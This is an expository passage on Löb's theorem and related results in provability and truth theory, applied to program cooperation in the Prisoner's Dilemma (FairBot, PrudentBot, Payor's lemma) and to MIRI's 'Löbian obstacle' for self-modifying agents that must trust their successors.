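FS avoids KF's mismatch, since it proves a sentence exactly when it proves that the sentence is true. Vann McGee showed what this costs in *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985). His theorem covers any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, has the rule from A to T(A), and proves three things about truth:

- No sentence is true together with its negation.
- If "if A then B" and A are true, so is B.
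- If all instances of a universal statement are true, so is the statement.

Every such theory is ω-inconsistent. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern, 2017) gives a short version of the proof. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence M equivalent to "not every sentence in the series M, 'M is true', ''M is true' is true', … is true".

1. Suppose every sentence in the series is true. Then M is true, and so is its equivalent, "not every sentence in the series is true".
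2. The second sentence in the series states that the first is true, the third states that the second is true, and so on. All these statements are true by assumption, and together they are the instances of "every sentence in the series is true". So that universal statement is true too.
3. A sentence and its negation are now both true, which the theory rules out. So the theory proves that not every sentence in the series is true.
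4. This is equivalent to M, so the theory proves M. By the rule from A to T(A), it also proves "M is true", "'M is true' is true" and so on.

The theory therefore proves, for each number n, that the nth sentence in the series is true, but it also proves that not all of the sentences are true. So no structure that satisfies the theory can contain only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Development Processes* (2025) calls this the main philosophical drawback of FS.

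Despite this drawback, all the arithmetical theorems of FS are correct. We can show this by starting with any guess about which sentences are true and revising it repeatedly, each time counting as true whatever holds under the previous guess. The liar sentence changes its truth value at every revision, but the axioms of FS hold after one revision, and each use of the rule from A to T(A) may require one more. A proof uses the rule only finitely many times, so every theorem of FS holds after enough revisions. The revisions don't change the ordinary numbers, so what FS proves about them is true. However, no single guess satisfies all the theorems of FS.

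Stern connects McGee's theorem to Gödel's. Call a sentence ω-true if it is true, it is true that it is true, and so on. If we allow Schütte's rule, which has infinitely many premises, ω-truth satisfies the three derivability conditions. By the reasoning of the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory then cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not ω-true. But that 0 = 1 is not ω-true follows at once from the principle that a sentence and its negation are never both true. McGee's theorem is in this sense a version of the second incompleteness theorem.

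### Can the language state that the liar is not true?

The liar sentence L is not true at any of Kripke's fixed points. But the language cannot truly state this fact, because its sentence "L is not true" is L itself, which is undefined. We can state it only in the metalanguage. Kripke acknowledged this, and wrote that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" was still present.

The difficulty extends to other descriptions of the liar. Since T(A) and A are interchangeable in Kripke's language, "L is neither true nor false" is equivalent to "L is both true and false", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) shows. Someone who believes the liar falls into a gap therefore has to reject both statements without asserting the negation of either.

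Kripke described one way to count "L is not true" as true. After reaching a fixed point, we can declare the truth predicate T false of every sentence it does not already apply to. This removes the truth-value gaps, but T does not apply to "L is not true", even though that sentence is now true. T still describes truth in the language before the change, so truth in the new language needs another predicate.

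McGee, Terence Parsons and Scott Soames have each argued, in effect, that a truth predicate does not need to express the further fact that the liar sentence fails to be true. They thereby defend the claim that the language contains its own truth predicate, but concede that the language cannot express everything we know about its sentences.

Hartry Field tried to express the missing fact by adding a notion of determinate truth, so that the liar is not determinately true. This notion allows a new paradox, "this sentence is not determinately true". Field therefore uses infinitely many such notions, each stronger than the last. Unlike Tarski's truth predicates, they all belong to one language, but no single one describes every paradoxical sentence.

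Graham Priest accepts that the liar is both true and not true, and gives up the rule that a contradiction implies everything. The liar's status can be stated in his theory, but critics reply that it is hard to state there that an ordinary sentence is *only* true. Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi argued in 2020 that the main non-classical theories all have a problem of this kind, because they cannot correctly characterize either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones. Tyler Burge, Charles Parsons and Michael Glanzberg regard the paradox's recurrence as the central feature of the liar, and explain it by changes in context. They have to explain why we cannot define "true in some context" and use it to construct another liar. "True at some level" creates the same difficulty for Tarski's hierarchy.

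## Why can a theory not vouch for its own proofs?

Kripke's construction leaves "this sentence is true" without a value, and we can consistently count it as true or as false. The diagonal lemma gives a similar sentence about provability, a sentence H for which a theory T proves H ↔ □H. In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked whether T proves H.

A consistent T cannot refute H. If T proved ¬H, it would also prove that H has no proof in T, and therefore Con(T), which the second theorem rules out. It is harder to see whether T proves H or leaves it undecided.

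Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula we use for provability. He required only that T prove the formula for the codes of T's theorems and for no other numbers. Halbach and Visser, in *The Henkin Sentence*, describe two simple formulas suggested by Henkin that meet this condition, "x is provable or x = q" and "x is provable and x ≠ q". In each, q is the code of the sentence we get by replacing x with q. The "or" sentence is then provable, because q = q, and the "and" sentence is refutable. But Henkin objected that "provable or equal to q" does not express the same thing as "provable", and that his question about the usual formula was still open.

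Martin Löb, then at the University of Leeds, answered Henkin's question in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955). He showed that T proves H when the usual formula expresses provability. The journal's referee noticed that Löb's method proved a more general theorem, which Löb then published. Henkin later told Visser that he had been the referee.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. It holds for every theory whose provability predicate satisfies the three derivability conditions. Henkin's question is a special case, since T proves □H → H.

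The proof follows an everyday-language argument at the end of Löb's paper that appears to prove any sentence. Textbooks often use it to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists."

1. Suppose S is true.
2. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is S itself.
3. Since we have supposed that S is true, Santa Claus exists.
4. We have now shown that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. This is S, so S is true.
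5. By steps 2 and 3, Santa Claus exists.

Arithmetic cannot define its own truth, so Löb used provability instead. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). Suppose T proves □A → A.

1. T proves L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. T proves □L → □(□L → A), by D1 and D3.
3. T proves □L → (□□L → □A), by D3.
4. T proves □L → □□L, by D2.
5. T proves □L → □A, from lines 3 and 4.
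6. T proves □L → A, from line 5 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
7. T proves L, from line 6 and the choice of L.
8. T proves □L, by D1.
9. T proves A, from lines 6 and 8.

Without the assumption, the argument stops at line 5, where we have shown only that A is provable if L is. In the Santa Claus argument, we can always infer S from "S is true", but we can infer a sentence from its provability only where we have assumed that we can.

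The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Since T proves that 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second theorem. Suppose T proves □A → A, and add ¬A to T as an axiom. The new theory proves ¬□A, the statement that T does not prove A. It also proves that if T does not prove A, then adding ¬A to T produces no contradiction. The new theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent, which means that T already proves A.

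### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A reflection principle for a theory T is the schema "if T proves A, then A". In 1933 Gödel remarked that no consistent theory containing arithmetic proves every instance of this schema for itself, because one instance is equivalent to the theory's consistency. Löb's theorem gives the stronger result that T proves an instance only when it already proves A, in which case the instance is trivial because anything implies a theorem.

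For example, PA does not prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. By Löb's theorem, it also does not prove the conditional "if PA proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, then every one does". If PA is consistent, this conditional is true because its first half is false.

PA does prove "if t is a proof of A, then A" for any particular text t, as we saw with explicit reflection. Someone who reasons in PA can therefore check a proof and accept its conclusion. But suppose they learn only that a proof of A exists, perhaps from a reliable machine that has deleted the proof. To conclude A, they need □A → A, which PA proves only if it proves A.

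There are two common forms of reflection:

- Local reflection has an axiom □A → A for each sentence A.
- Uniform reflection has an axiom for each formula A(x), which says that for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n).

Uniform reflection is stronger than local reflection because one axiom covers infinitely many sentences. PA proves Goodstein's theorem for each starting number separately, and it also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. PA with uniform reflection therefore proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Local reflection is not enough, because it gives a separate axiom for each starting number.

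### Adding reflection again and again

We can extend PA with a new axiom schema, reflection for PA. If PA's theorems are true, so are the new axioms. Call PA T₀ and the extended theory T₁. T₁ proves Con(PA), but by Löb's theorem it does not prove reflection for T₁. Adding that schema gives T₂, and we can continue to T₃, T₄ and so on.

T_ω is the union of all these theories. Any proof in T_ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is a proof in some T_n. T_ω proves reflection for each T_n separately, but it does not prove reflection for T_ω itself, which would cover every T_n at once. Adding reflection for T_ω gives T_(ω+1), and the construction continues through the ordinals.

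To state reflection for T_ω, we need a formula that describes its infinitely many axioms, in effect a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Two programs may list the same theories even though PA cannot prove that they do. Turing used this fact in his Princeton dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939), to prove that for every true universal arithmetical statement, some description of ω + 1 leads to a theory that proves it. His proof needs only the consistency statements that reflection implies.

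1. Write a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on for as long as every number it has checked has P. Let U be the union of all the theories on the program's list. If the program finds a number without P, it puts U + Con(U) on the list from then on. (A program can refer to its own list by a construction like the diagonal lemma.)
2. If some number lacked P, then U would contain Con(U). By the second theorem, U would be inconsistent.
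3. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves that if U is consistent, every number has P.
4. The theory at ω + 1 proves Con(U), so it proves that every number has P.

Since every number does have P, the program lists only the ordinary theories, and U is T_ω. But we can know this only if we already know that every number has P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the proof does not need the infinitely many added axioms. A strange description of PA is enough, one that lists PA's axioms and adds 0 = 1 if some number lacks P. If every number has P, this list contains exactly PA's axioms, but PA proves that if the list is consistent, every number has P.

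Turing hoped that repeated local reflection would also prove every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", where A is checkable. Feferman showed in 1962 that it does not. According to *Iterating reflection over intuitionistic arithmetic* (2024), repeated local reflection over PA proves exactly what follows from PA and the true universal arithmetical statements. It proves nothing more because each new axiom has the form "if T_a proves A, then A". If T_a does not prove A, then "T_a does not prove A" is a true universal statement, and the axiom follows from it. If T_a does prove A, the axiom adds nothing, since it follows from A.

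Therefore, however often we repeat local reflection, we cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Suppose the theorem followed from PA and some true universal statements. We can combine the ones used in the proof into a single statement, "every number has P". PA alone would then prove that for every m there is a k such that either the Goodstein sequence from m reaches 0 within k steps or k lacks P. Since every number does have P, the smallest such k is the length of the sequence, which grows too fast with m for PA to prove that such a k always exists.

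With uniform reflection, Feferman proved that every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)), under a suitable description. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof:

1. For any sentence A of arithmetic, there is a computable ordering that is a well-ordering exactly when A is true.
2. Repeating uniform reflection along this ordering proves induction along it.
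3. PA together with this induction proves A.

They also show that an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough for any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, A(x, y, z)", where A is checkable. Each further pair of quantifiers raises the exponent of ω by one.

Each theory in Feferman's sequence proves reflection only for earlier theories. Löb's theorem applies to every one of them, so none proves reflection for itself. The union of the theories for all descriptions of ordinals contains every true sentence of arithmetic, but it is not a formal theory, because no machine can recognize which descriptions are of ordinals. We also cannot find a new truth this way unless we already have the means to recognize it, since the description of the ordinal encodes the sentence we want to prove. We could instead choose one description for each computable ordinal, each extending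 the ones before. Some such choices yield every true sentence of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying one is harder than identifying the true sentences. Feferman and Clifford Spector found other choices that cover all the computable ordinals but whose theories fail to prove some true universal statement.

### Provability logic

The reasoning in Löb's proof uses only □ and the logical connectives. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is a formal system for such reasoning. Its formulas contain letters for sentences, the connectives and □, but no quantifiers. Its axioms are the tautologies, □(A → B) → (□A → □B), and a formal version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. Its rules are modus ponens and the rule from A to □A. Condition D2 follows from these. In 1976 Robert Solovay published a proof that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves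 every sentence we get by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences. GL is therefore a complete account of what PA can prove about its own provability in this restricted language. It is also decidable, although PA is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin showed in 1975 that in GL we can replace self-referential sentences with ordinary ones. If every occurrence of p in a formula F(p) is inside a □, then p ↔ F(p) has a solution without p, and all its solutions are equivalent. For Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p the solution is the consistency statement, and for Henkin's equation p ↔ □p it is any theorem, such as 0 = 0.

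### Two programs that cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, yet both players do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. Several economists and computer scientists proposed a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate, but adding a comment to one of them makes both defect. A program that runs its opponent to see what it does never finishes if the opponent does the same.

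In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues study a program they call FairBot. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. Vladimir Slepnev had shown that FairBot cooperates with itself. The proof also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

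1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because this is how the programs work.
2. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of both gives a proof of each.
3. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each search therefore succeeds, and both programs cooperate. The outcome depends only on whether a proof exists, and Löb's theorem shows that one does. Most people expect both to defect because neither program seems able to go first, but the programs don't move in sequence. The same argument can also lead to mutual defection, which happens if each program instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other defects.

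If everything PA proves about programs is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gives up a point. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA + Con(PA) that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

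| Program | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

PrudentBot needs the stronger theory because of the second incompleteness theorem. To prove that FairBot defects against "always defect", we have to show that PA has no proof that "always defect" cooperates. PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable in PA, but PA + Con(PA) can prove that this one is. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, it would not cooperate even with itself.

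*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls cooperation of this kind fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the theories can determine whether it succeeds. FairBot is less sensitive to such differences. Two FairBots cooperate even if one searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA) and the other in PA + ¬Con(PA), because both theories contain PA, and PA proves everything the argument requires.

### Searches of limited length

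FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no actual program can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, replaced □A with □ₖA, which means that A has a proof of at most k characters. For any particular k, PA proves □ₖA → A for every sentence A, by checking all texts of that length. Critch's theorem concerns a single proof that covers every k:

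Let p(k) be a formula about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then there is a number K such that PA proves p(k) for every k above K.

The proof follows Löb's while keeping track of proof lengths. A proof about a particular k has to contain k, which takes about log k digits. Condition D2 also needs a bound on the length of a proof that a given proof is valid. Critch expects this length to be at most proportional to that of the given proof in practical proof systems, and in that case f only has to grow faster than log k.

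Let FairBotₖ be a FairBot that searches proofs of up to k characters, and let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with itself". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates. Here f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k, so the theorem applies. For small k the search fails and both copies defect, but above some threshold they cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen at large k, and reports that they all gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

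Critch also proved that two different programs cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and if their limits are high enough. The limits have to increase with the length of the opponent's code, because proofs about longer programs are longer. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found another route to cooperation, which Critch published in 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Payor's lemma is that if T proves □(□A → A) → A, then T proves A.

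1. T proves A → (□A → A), because this is a tautology.
2. T proves □A → □(□A → A), by D1 and D3.
3. T proves □A → A, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. T proves □(□A → A), by D1.
5. T proves A, from line 4 and the assumption.

This proof does not use D2, the condition that T proves □A → □□A, or an extra sentence constructed with the diagonal lemma. For provability in PA, Payor's Lemma adds nothing to Löb's theorem, because □(□A → A) is equivalent to □A. But *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in every logic with D1 and D3, including a logic of belief in which people can believe something without believing that they believe it.

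Critch applied the lemma to groups. Let E be "everyone in the group cooperates", and let □E now mean that every member's theory proves E. Each member cooperates if its theory proves □E → E, meaning that verified cooperation would lead to actual cooperation. If all the theories prove this, everyone cooperates, so □(□E → E) → E holds. By the lemma, everyone does cooperate. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch describes this as cooperation "on the basis of verified trustworthiness". The proof takes about six lines, while one that first proves Löb's theorem takes about eighteen.

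A reader of Critch's original post worried that members would also cooperate if they could prove that no proof of E exists, since □E → E would then be trivially true. If all the members use PA, this can happen only if PA is inconsistent, because a proof in PA that some sentence is unprovable in PA would also prove Con(PA).

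## Why does an agent that acts on proofs distrust an equal successor?

FairBot makes one decision about one other program, but a machine that improves its own software has to decide whether to approve a replacement that may itself approve further replacements. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked what happens if such a machine acts only on proofs. Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, turned out to prevent the machine from approving a replacement that reasons as it does.

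### Trust without prediction

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 under another name. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that people control their environment through the tools and strategies their intelligence lets them develop, and that a machine much more intelligent than people could develop its own. MIRI therefore wanted to understand such machines before anyone built one. A machine that can write software might also rewrite itself many times, and its designers would want its goals to survive every revision.

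Jürgen Schmidhuber had already described a self-rewriting program, the Gödel machine. Bill Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching has the highest expected utility. But the benefit of switching may depend on actions the new program later takes because of its own proofs. If so, the old program needs a reason to trust those proofs.

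Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent, in which the parent writes a successor with the same goal and hands over to it. A design "tiles" if it approves successors of the same design without end, like identical tiles covering a floor. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their draft, Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Both also worked on FairBot.

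A parent could check a successor by working out everything it will do, but then the parent would already have the answers it wanted the successor to find. The programmers of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, yet they can expect it to beat them because they know how it chooses. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff similarly required that a parent could use general facts about how its successor selects actions, but must not need to know the actions themselves. They called this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss the problem as "Vingean reflection" in *Embedded Agency*.

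### The model and its missing step

The agents live in a world that is fully known, deterministic and closed to outside influence. An agent has a goal G, which every outcome either achieves or fails to achieve. It performs an action only if it has a proof in a formal theory T that the action achieves G.

For example, the goal might be for two registers to hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. An agent is allowed to write 2 and 6, because T proves that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. It is not allowed to write 3 and 5, because their product is 15.

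Now suppose the agent considers building a successor to find the numbers. The successor has the same goal, theory T and rule. Building it is an action, so the parent needs a proof that building it achieves G. The obvious proof would go as follows.

1. The parent inspects the successor's code. It proves that the successor writes a pair of numbers only after finding a proof in T that writing this pair achieves G.
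2. So whatever pair the successor writes, T proves that writing it achieves G.
3. So whatever pair the successor writes, writing it achieves G.
4. So building the successor achieves G.

(If the successor's search might fail, the parent can count untouched registers as an acceptable outcome.)

The parent can prove steps 1 and 2 by examining the code, but getting from step 2 to step 3 requires a reflection principle. Let A(a, b) be the statement "if the successor writes a and b, then G". The parent has to know that for all a and b, if T proves A(a, b), then A(a, b) holds. This is an instance of uniform reflection for T, the same theory the parent reasons in.

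By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves A(a, b), then A(a, b)" only for pairs where it already proves A(a, b). For example, 5 and 5 do not sum to 8, so a proof of A(5, 5) would amount to a proof that the successor will not write 5 and 5. But the successor's rule allows it to write any pair a and b for which it finds a proof of A(a, b). If it found a proof of A(5, 5) first, it would write 5 and 5 and miss the goal. To rule that out for every wrong pair, the parent would have to work out how the successor's search will go.

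In this small example, the parent could run the search itself, see that the successor stops at 2 and 6, and approve it without any reflection principle. It could also build a successor that adds and multiplies the numbers before writing them, instead of looking for proofs. The difficulty arises when no such test settles whether an action achieves the goal and the parent cannot do the successor's work in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. In the obvious formalism, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that uses an equally strong theory.

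### How strength runs out

A parent with a stronger theory can take step 3. The earlier series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on starts with PA and adds reflection at each step, here in its uniform form. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because T₁ has the required reflection principle as an axiom. But the successor cannot approve another agent that uses T₀.

| Generation | Theory it uses | Strongest theory in the series it can approve |
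|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | none |

The fourth agent can still approve even weaker successors that use only finitely many of PA's axioms, since PA proves reflection for each finite part of itself.

An agent that modifies itself loses as much strength as one that builds a separate agent. Even if it wants only to correct a small fault in its code, the corrected version counts as a successor and has to use a weaker theory. These weaker theories also limit what later agents can do. T₁ proves that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but T₀ does not, so the fourth agent could not carry out a plan that depends on this theorem.

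Starting with an infinite ordinal only postpones the problem. A parent that uses T_ω, the union of these theories, can approve a successor that uses any one of them, but not one that uses T_ω itself, so it has to choose a particular theory. If it chooses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, at most a million further generations can follow within the series. An agent that starts at T_(ω·2) can first hand over to one at T_(ω+5), which can hand over five times before an agent has to choose a finite number.

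Every such line of agents ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Gentzen used this fact to show that his reductions of a supposed contradiction must stop. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff take the idea of measuring a theory's strength by ordinals from the work he began. On this measure, a larger starting ordinal allows a longer but still finite line of agents.

### A reasoner who cannot accept what he would accept

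Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a similar difficulty in an argument about predicative reasoning. Feferman and Schütte had placed the limit of such reasoning at the ordinal Γ₀, a view the mathematician Nik Weaver disputed in 2005.

Γ₀ is the limit of a sequence of smaller ordinals. A predicative reasoner can prove that each ordinal in the sequence is well-ordered, and gets from each to the next by essentially the same argument. If he could conclude that all of them are well-ordered, he would have reached Γ₀. So anyone who thinks the reasoner stops short of Γ₀ has to explain why the reasoner cannot draw this conclusion.

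In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, Weaver considered several explanations. One was that the reasoner sees that he would accept a proof of each statement, but cannot go from this to accepting all the statements. Weaver doubted this explanation, remarking that "it is difficult to imagine a plausible set of beliefs" that would prevent the step.

An agent that believes only what PA proves has such a set of beliefs. It can prove that PA proves Goodstein's theorem for each starting number, but it cannot conclude that the theorem holds for every starting number. As Weaver's remark shows, this is strange as well as inconvenient, because we expect a rational person who knows he would accept every statement in a list to accept the whole list. PA shows that a precisely defined reasoner can fail to do this without making a logical mistake.

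### Four desiderata

The 2013 paper sets out four properties that a satisfactory account of self-modifying agents should have:

- **Indefinitely tiling trust:** an agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, and the strength of their theories never falls below a fixed level.
- **Coherent quantified belief:** an agent that believes it can prove A(n) for every n also believes that A(n) holds for every n.
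- **Reflective trust:** an agent that knows it could prove A can act on A without first producing the proof.
- **Naturalistic trust:** an agent can rely on something in its environment that it knows to reason correctly, such as another machine.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) illustrates naturalistic trust with a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports that it has proved A, and the machine may act if A is true. The report establishes only that A is provable, so the machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it knows that the check will succeed.

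Reflective trust can fail even without an assistant. Suppose the machine has a short proof that a certain procedure will produce a proof of A, but the proof of A would be astronomically long. The machine has then proved that A is provable, but it can never act on A because it can't finish the proof of A itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether anyone could design a theory with coherent quantified belief in the strict sense. Weaver also proved that no consistent formal theory containing PA can have this property. Let C(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. By the reasoning behind Artemov's "fake proofs", the theory proves that, for every n, it has a proof of C(n). If it had coherent quantified belief, it would also prove that C(n) holds for every n. But that statement asserts the theory's own consistency, so the theory cannot prove it if it is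 consistent.

For a single action, the other two kinds of trust are easier to restore. Weaver suggests changing the machine's rule so that whenever it may act on A, it may also act on a proof that A is provable. The machine could then use its assistant's report, or its own knowledge that a very long proof exists. But this does not solve the problem of the parent and its successor, because the parent has to establish in advance that every judgement the successor might act on will be correct, rather than accept one report about one sentence.

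### What the result was meant to establish

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the most straightforward formal description of a self-modifying agent fails, and took this as a sign that something was missing from the theory of such agents. An agent should be able to improve its code without having to give up some of its mathematics, let alone change its goals. They did not claim that the Löbian obstacle would stop anyone from building AI, or that a real agent would look like the one in their model. Their paper proposes two technical ways around the obstacle, but they considered neither a realistic design.

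Hibbard pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from a shift away from logic towards statistical learning, which is a good reason not to read the model as a forecast. The more general question remains, because a system that learns from data may also have to judge a successor whose actions it cannot predict. Opinions about the model's value still differ. *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care* defends its relevance to alignment a decade after the model was published, while *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) keeps the question of tiling but replaces the proof-seeking agents with expected utility maximizers.

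### Can an agent simply believe that its logic is sound?

People trust their own reasoning without proving it sound, so perhaps a machine could do the same. Under this proposal, the agent keeps its theory T unchanged and assumes, outside T, that whatever T proves is true of its world. It should then accept any valid proof in T, whether it found the proof itself or received it from a successor. Löb's theorem shows only that the agent cannot prove this assumption in T, and the proposal does not require such a proof.

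If the assumption plays no part in the agent's decisions, the agent still lacks step 3 and does not build the successor. If it does play a part, the agent is acting on T together with reflection for T, which is a stronger theory than T. The agent can then trust a successor that uses only T, but not one that also uses the assumption, because the assumption covers only what T proves on its own. An assumption that also covered conclusions drawn with its help would have to assert its own soundness, and adding it to T as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

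A defender can correctly answer that the successor does not need the assumption if it only supplies proofs in T, and Weaver's change to the rule has much the same effect. But if the successor also has to decide whether to build a third agent that acts on proofs in T, it needs step 3 for that decision, and T does not provide it. If the successor may use the assumption as well, its parent can no longer approve it on the same grounds.

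## Can logic alone restore trust between equals?

In the series T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each agent trusts a successor that uses the theory before its own, so every line of agents eventually reaches T₀ and has to stop. Suppose instead that the first agent uses U₀, which consists of PA and uniform reflection for U₁. Its successor uses U₁, which consists of PA and uniform reflection for U₂, and so on without end. The diagonal lemma lets us define all these theories at once, although each refers to the next. Every agent could then approve its successor, and no theory in the series would be weaker than PA.

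### Why the simple repair fails

All of these theories are inconsistent. They differ only in their numbering, so if we raise every number by one, a proof in U₀ should become a proof in U₁. U₀ can prove this, and it has reflection for U₁, so it would also have reflection for itself, which Löb's theorem forbids. We can make the argument exact by applying Löb's theorem to the whole series:

1. Suppose PA proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent. Each Uₙ contains PA, so it proves in particular that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
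2. But Uₙ also proves, by reflection, that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. So every Uₙ is inconsistent.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2. So PA proves "if PA proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent, then every Uₙ is inconsistent".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every Uₙ is inconsistent. PA's theorems are true, so they all are.

This argument works for any sequence of theories in which each proves the next one consistent, as long as PA can prove this about the whole sequence at once.

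### Herreshoff's sequence

Herreshoff avoided the contradiction with a condition that PA can check for each theory separately but not for all of them together. His theory Hₙ consists of PA and, for every formula A(x), this axiom:

If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then for every x, if Hₙ₊₁ proves A(x), then A(x).

If set theory is consistent, the condition is true for every n, and PA can confirm each case by calculation. An agent using H₅ checks that 5 does not code such a proof and can then approve a successor using H₆. But PA cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent. PA therefore cannot prove that, for every n, an agent using Hₙ can approve a successor using Hₙ₊₁, so the argument against the simple repair fails at step 3.

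In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proved that H₀ is consistent if set theory is. In outline, the proof uses a theory with a truth predicate for arithmetic, such as CT.

1. Suppose H₀ proves a false sentence. PA's axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, so one of the conditional axioms of H₀ is false.
2. This can happen only if the condition holds for 0 and H₁ proves a false sentence.
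3. The same reasoning applies to H₁, H₂ and so on. So the condition holds for every n, which means that set theory is consistent.
4. CT therefore proves that if H₀ is inconsistent, set theory is consistent. If H₀ really were inconsistent, CT could check the proof of the contradiction and conclude that set theory is consistent.
5. Set theory proves everything about numbers that CT proves, so it would prove its own consistency. By the second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

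The later theories are consistent too, because H₀ proves everything they prove.

However, every Hₙ also proves that set theory is *inconsistent*. To see why, suppose we add the axiom "set theory is consistent" to each of them. The condition then holds for every n without any calculation. Each enlarged theory also proves that the next one is consistent, because if the enlarged Hₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Hₙ₊₁ alone would prove that set theory is inconsistent. By reflection, set theory would then be inconsistent, contrary to the new axiom. PA proves this for the whole series at once, so the enlarged theories are inconsistent, just like U₀, U₁ and U₂, and each Hₙ therefore refutes the added axiom.

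An agent using H₀ therefore believes that some number m encodes a contradiction in set theory, and that the agent in generation m will have no grounds to trust its successor. Yet for any particular generation, it can prove that this failure does not occur there. H₀ is consistent but not 1-consistent. H₀ also proves that a machine searching set theory for a contradiction will eventually halt, so an agent told to do something "sooner or later" could plan to do it when that machine halts.

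### The procrastination paradox

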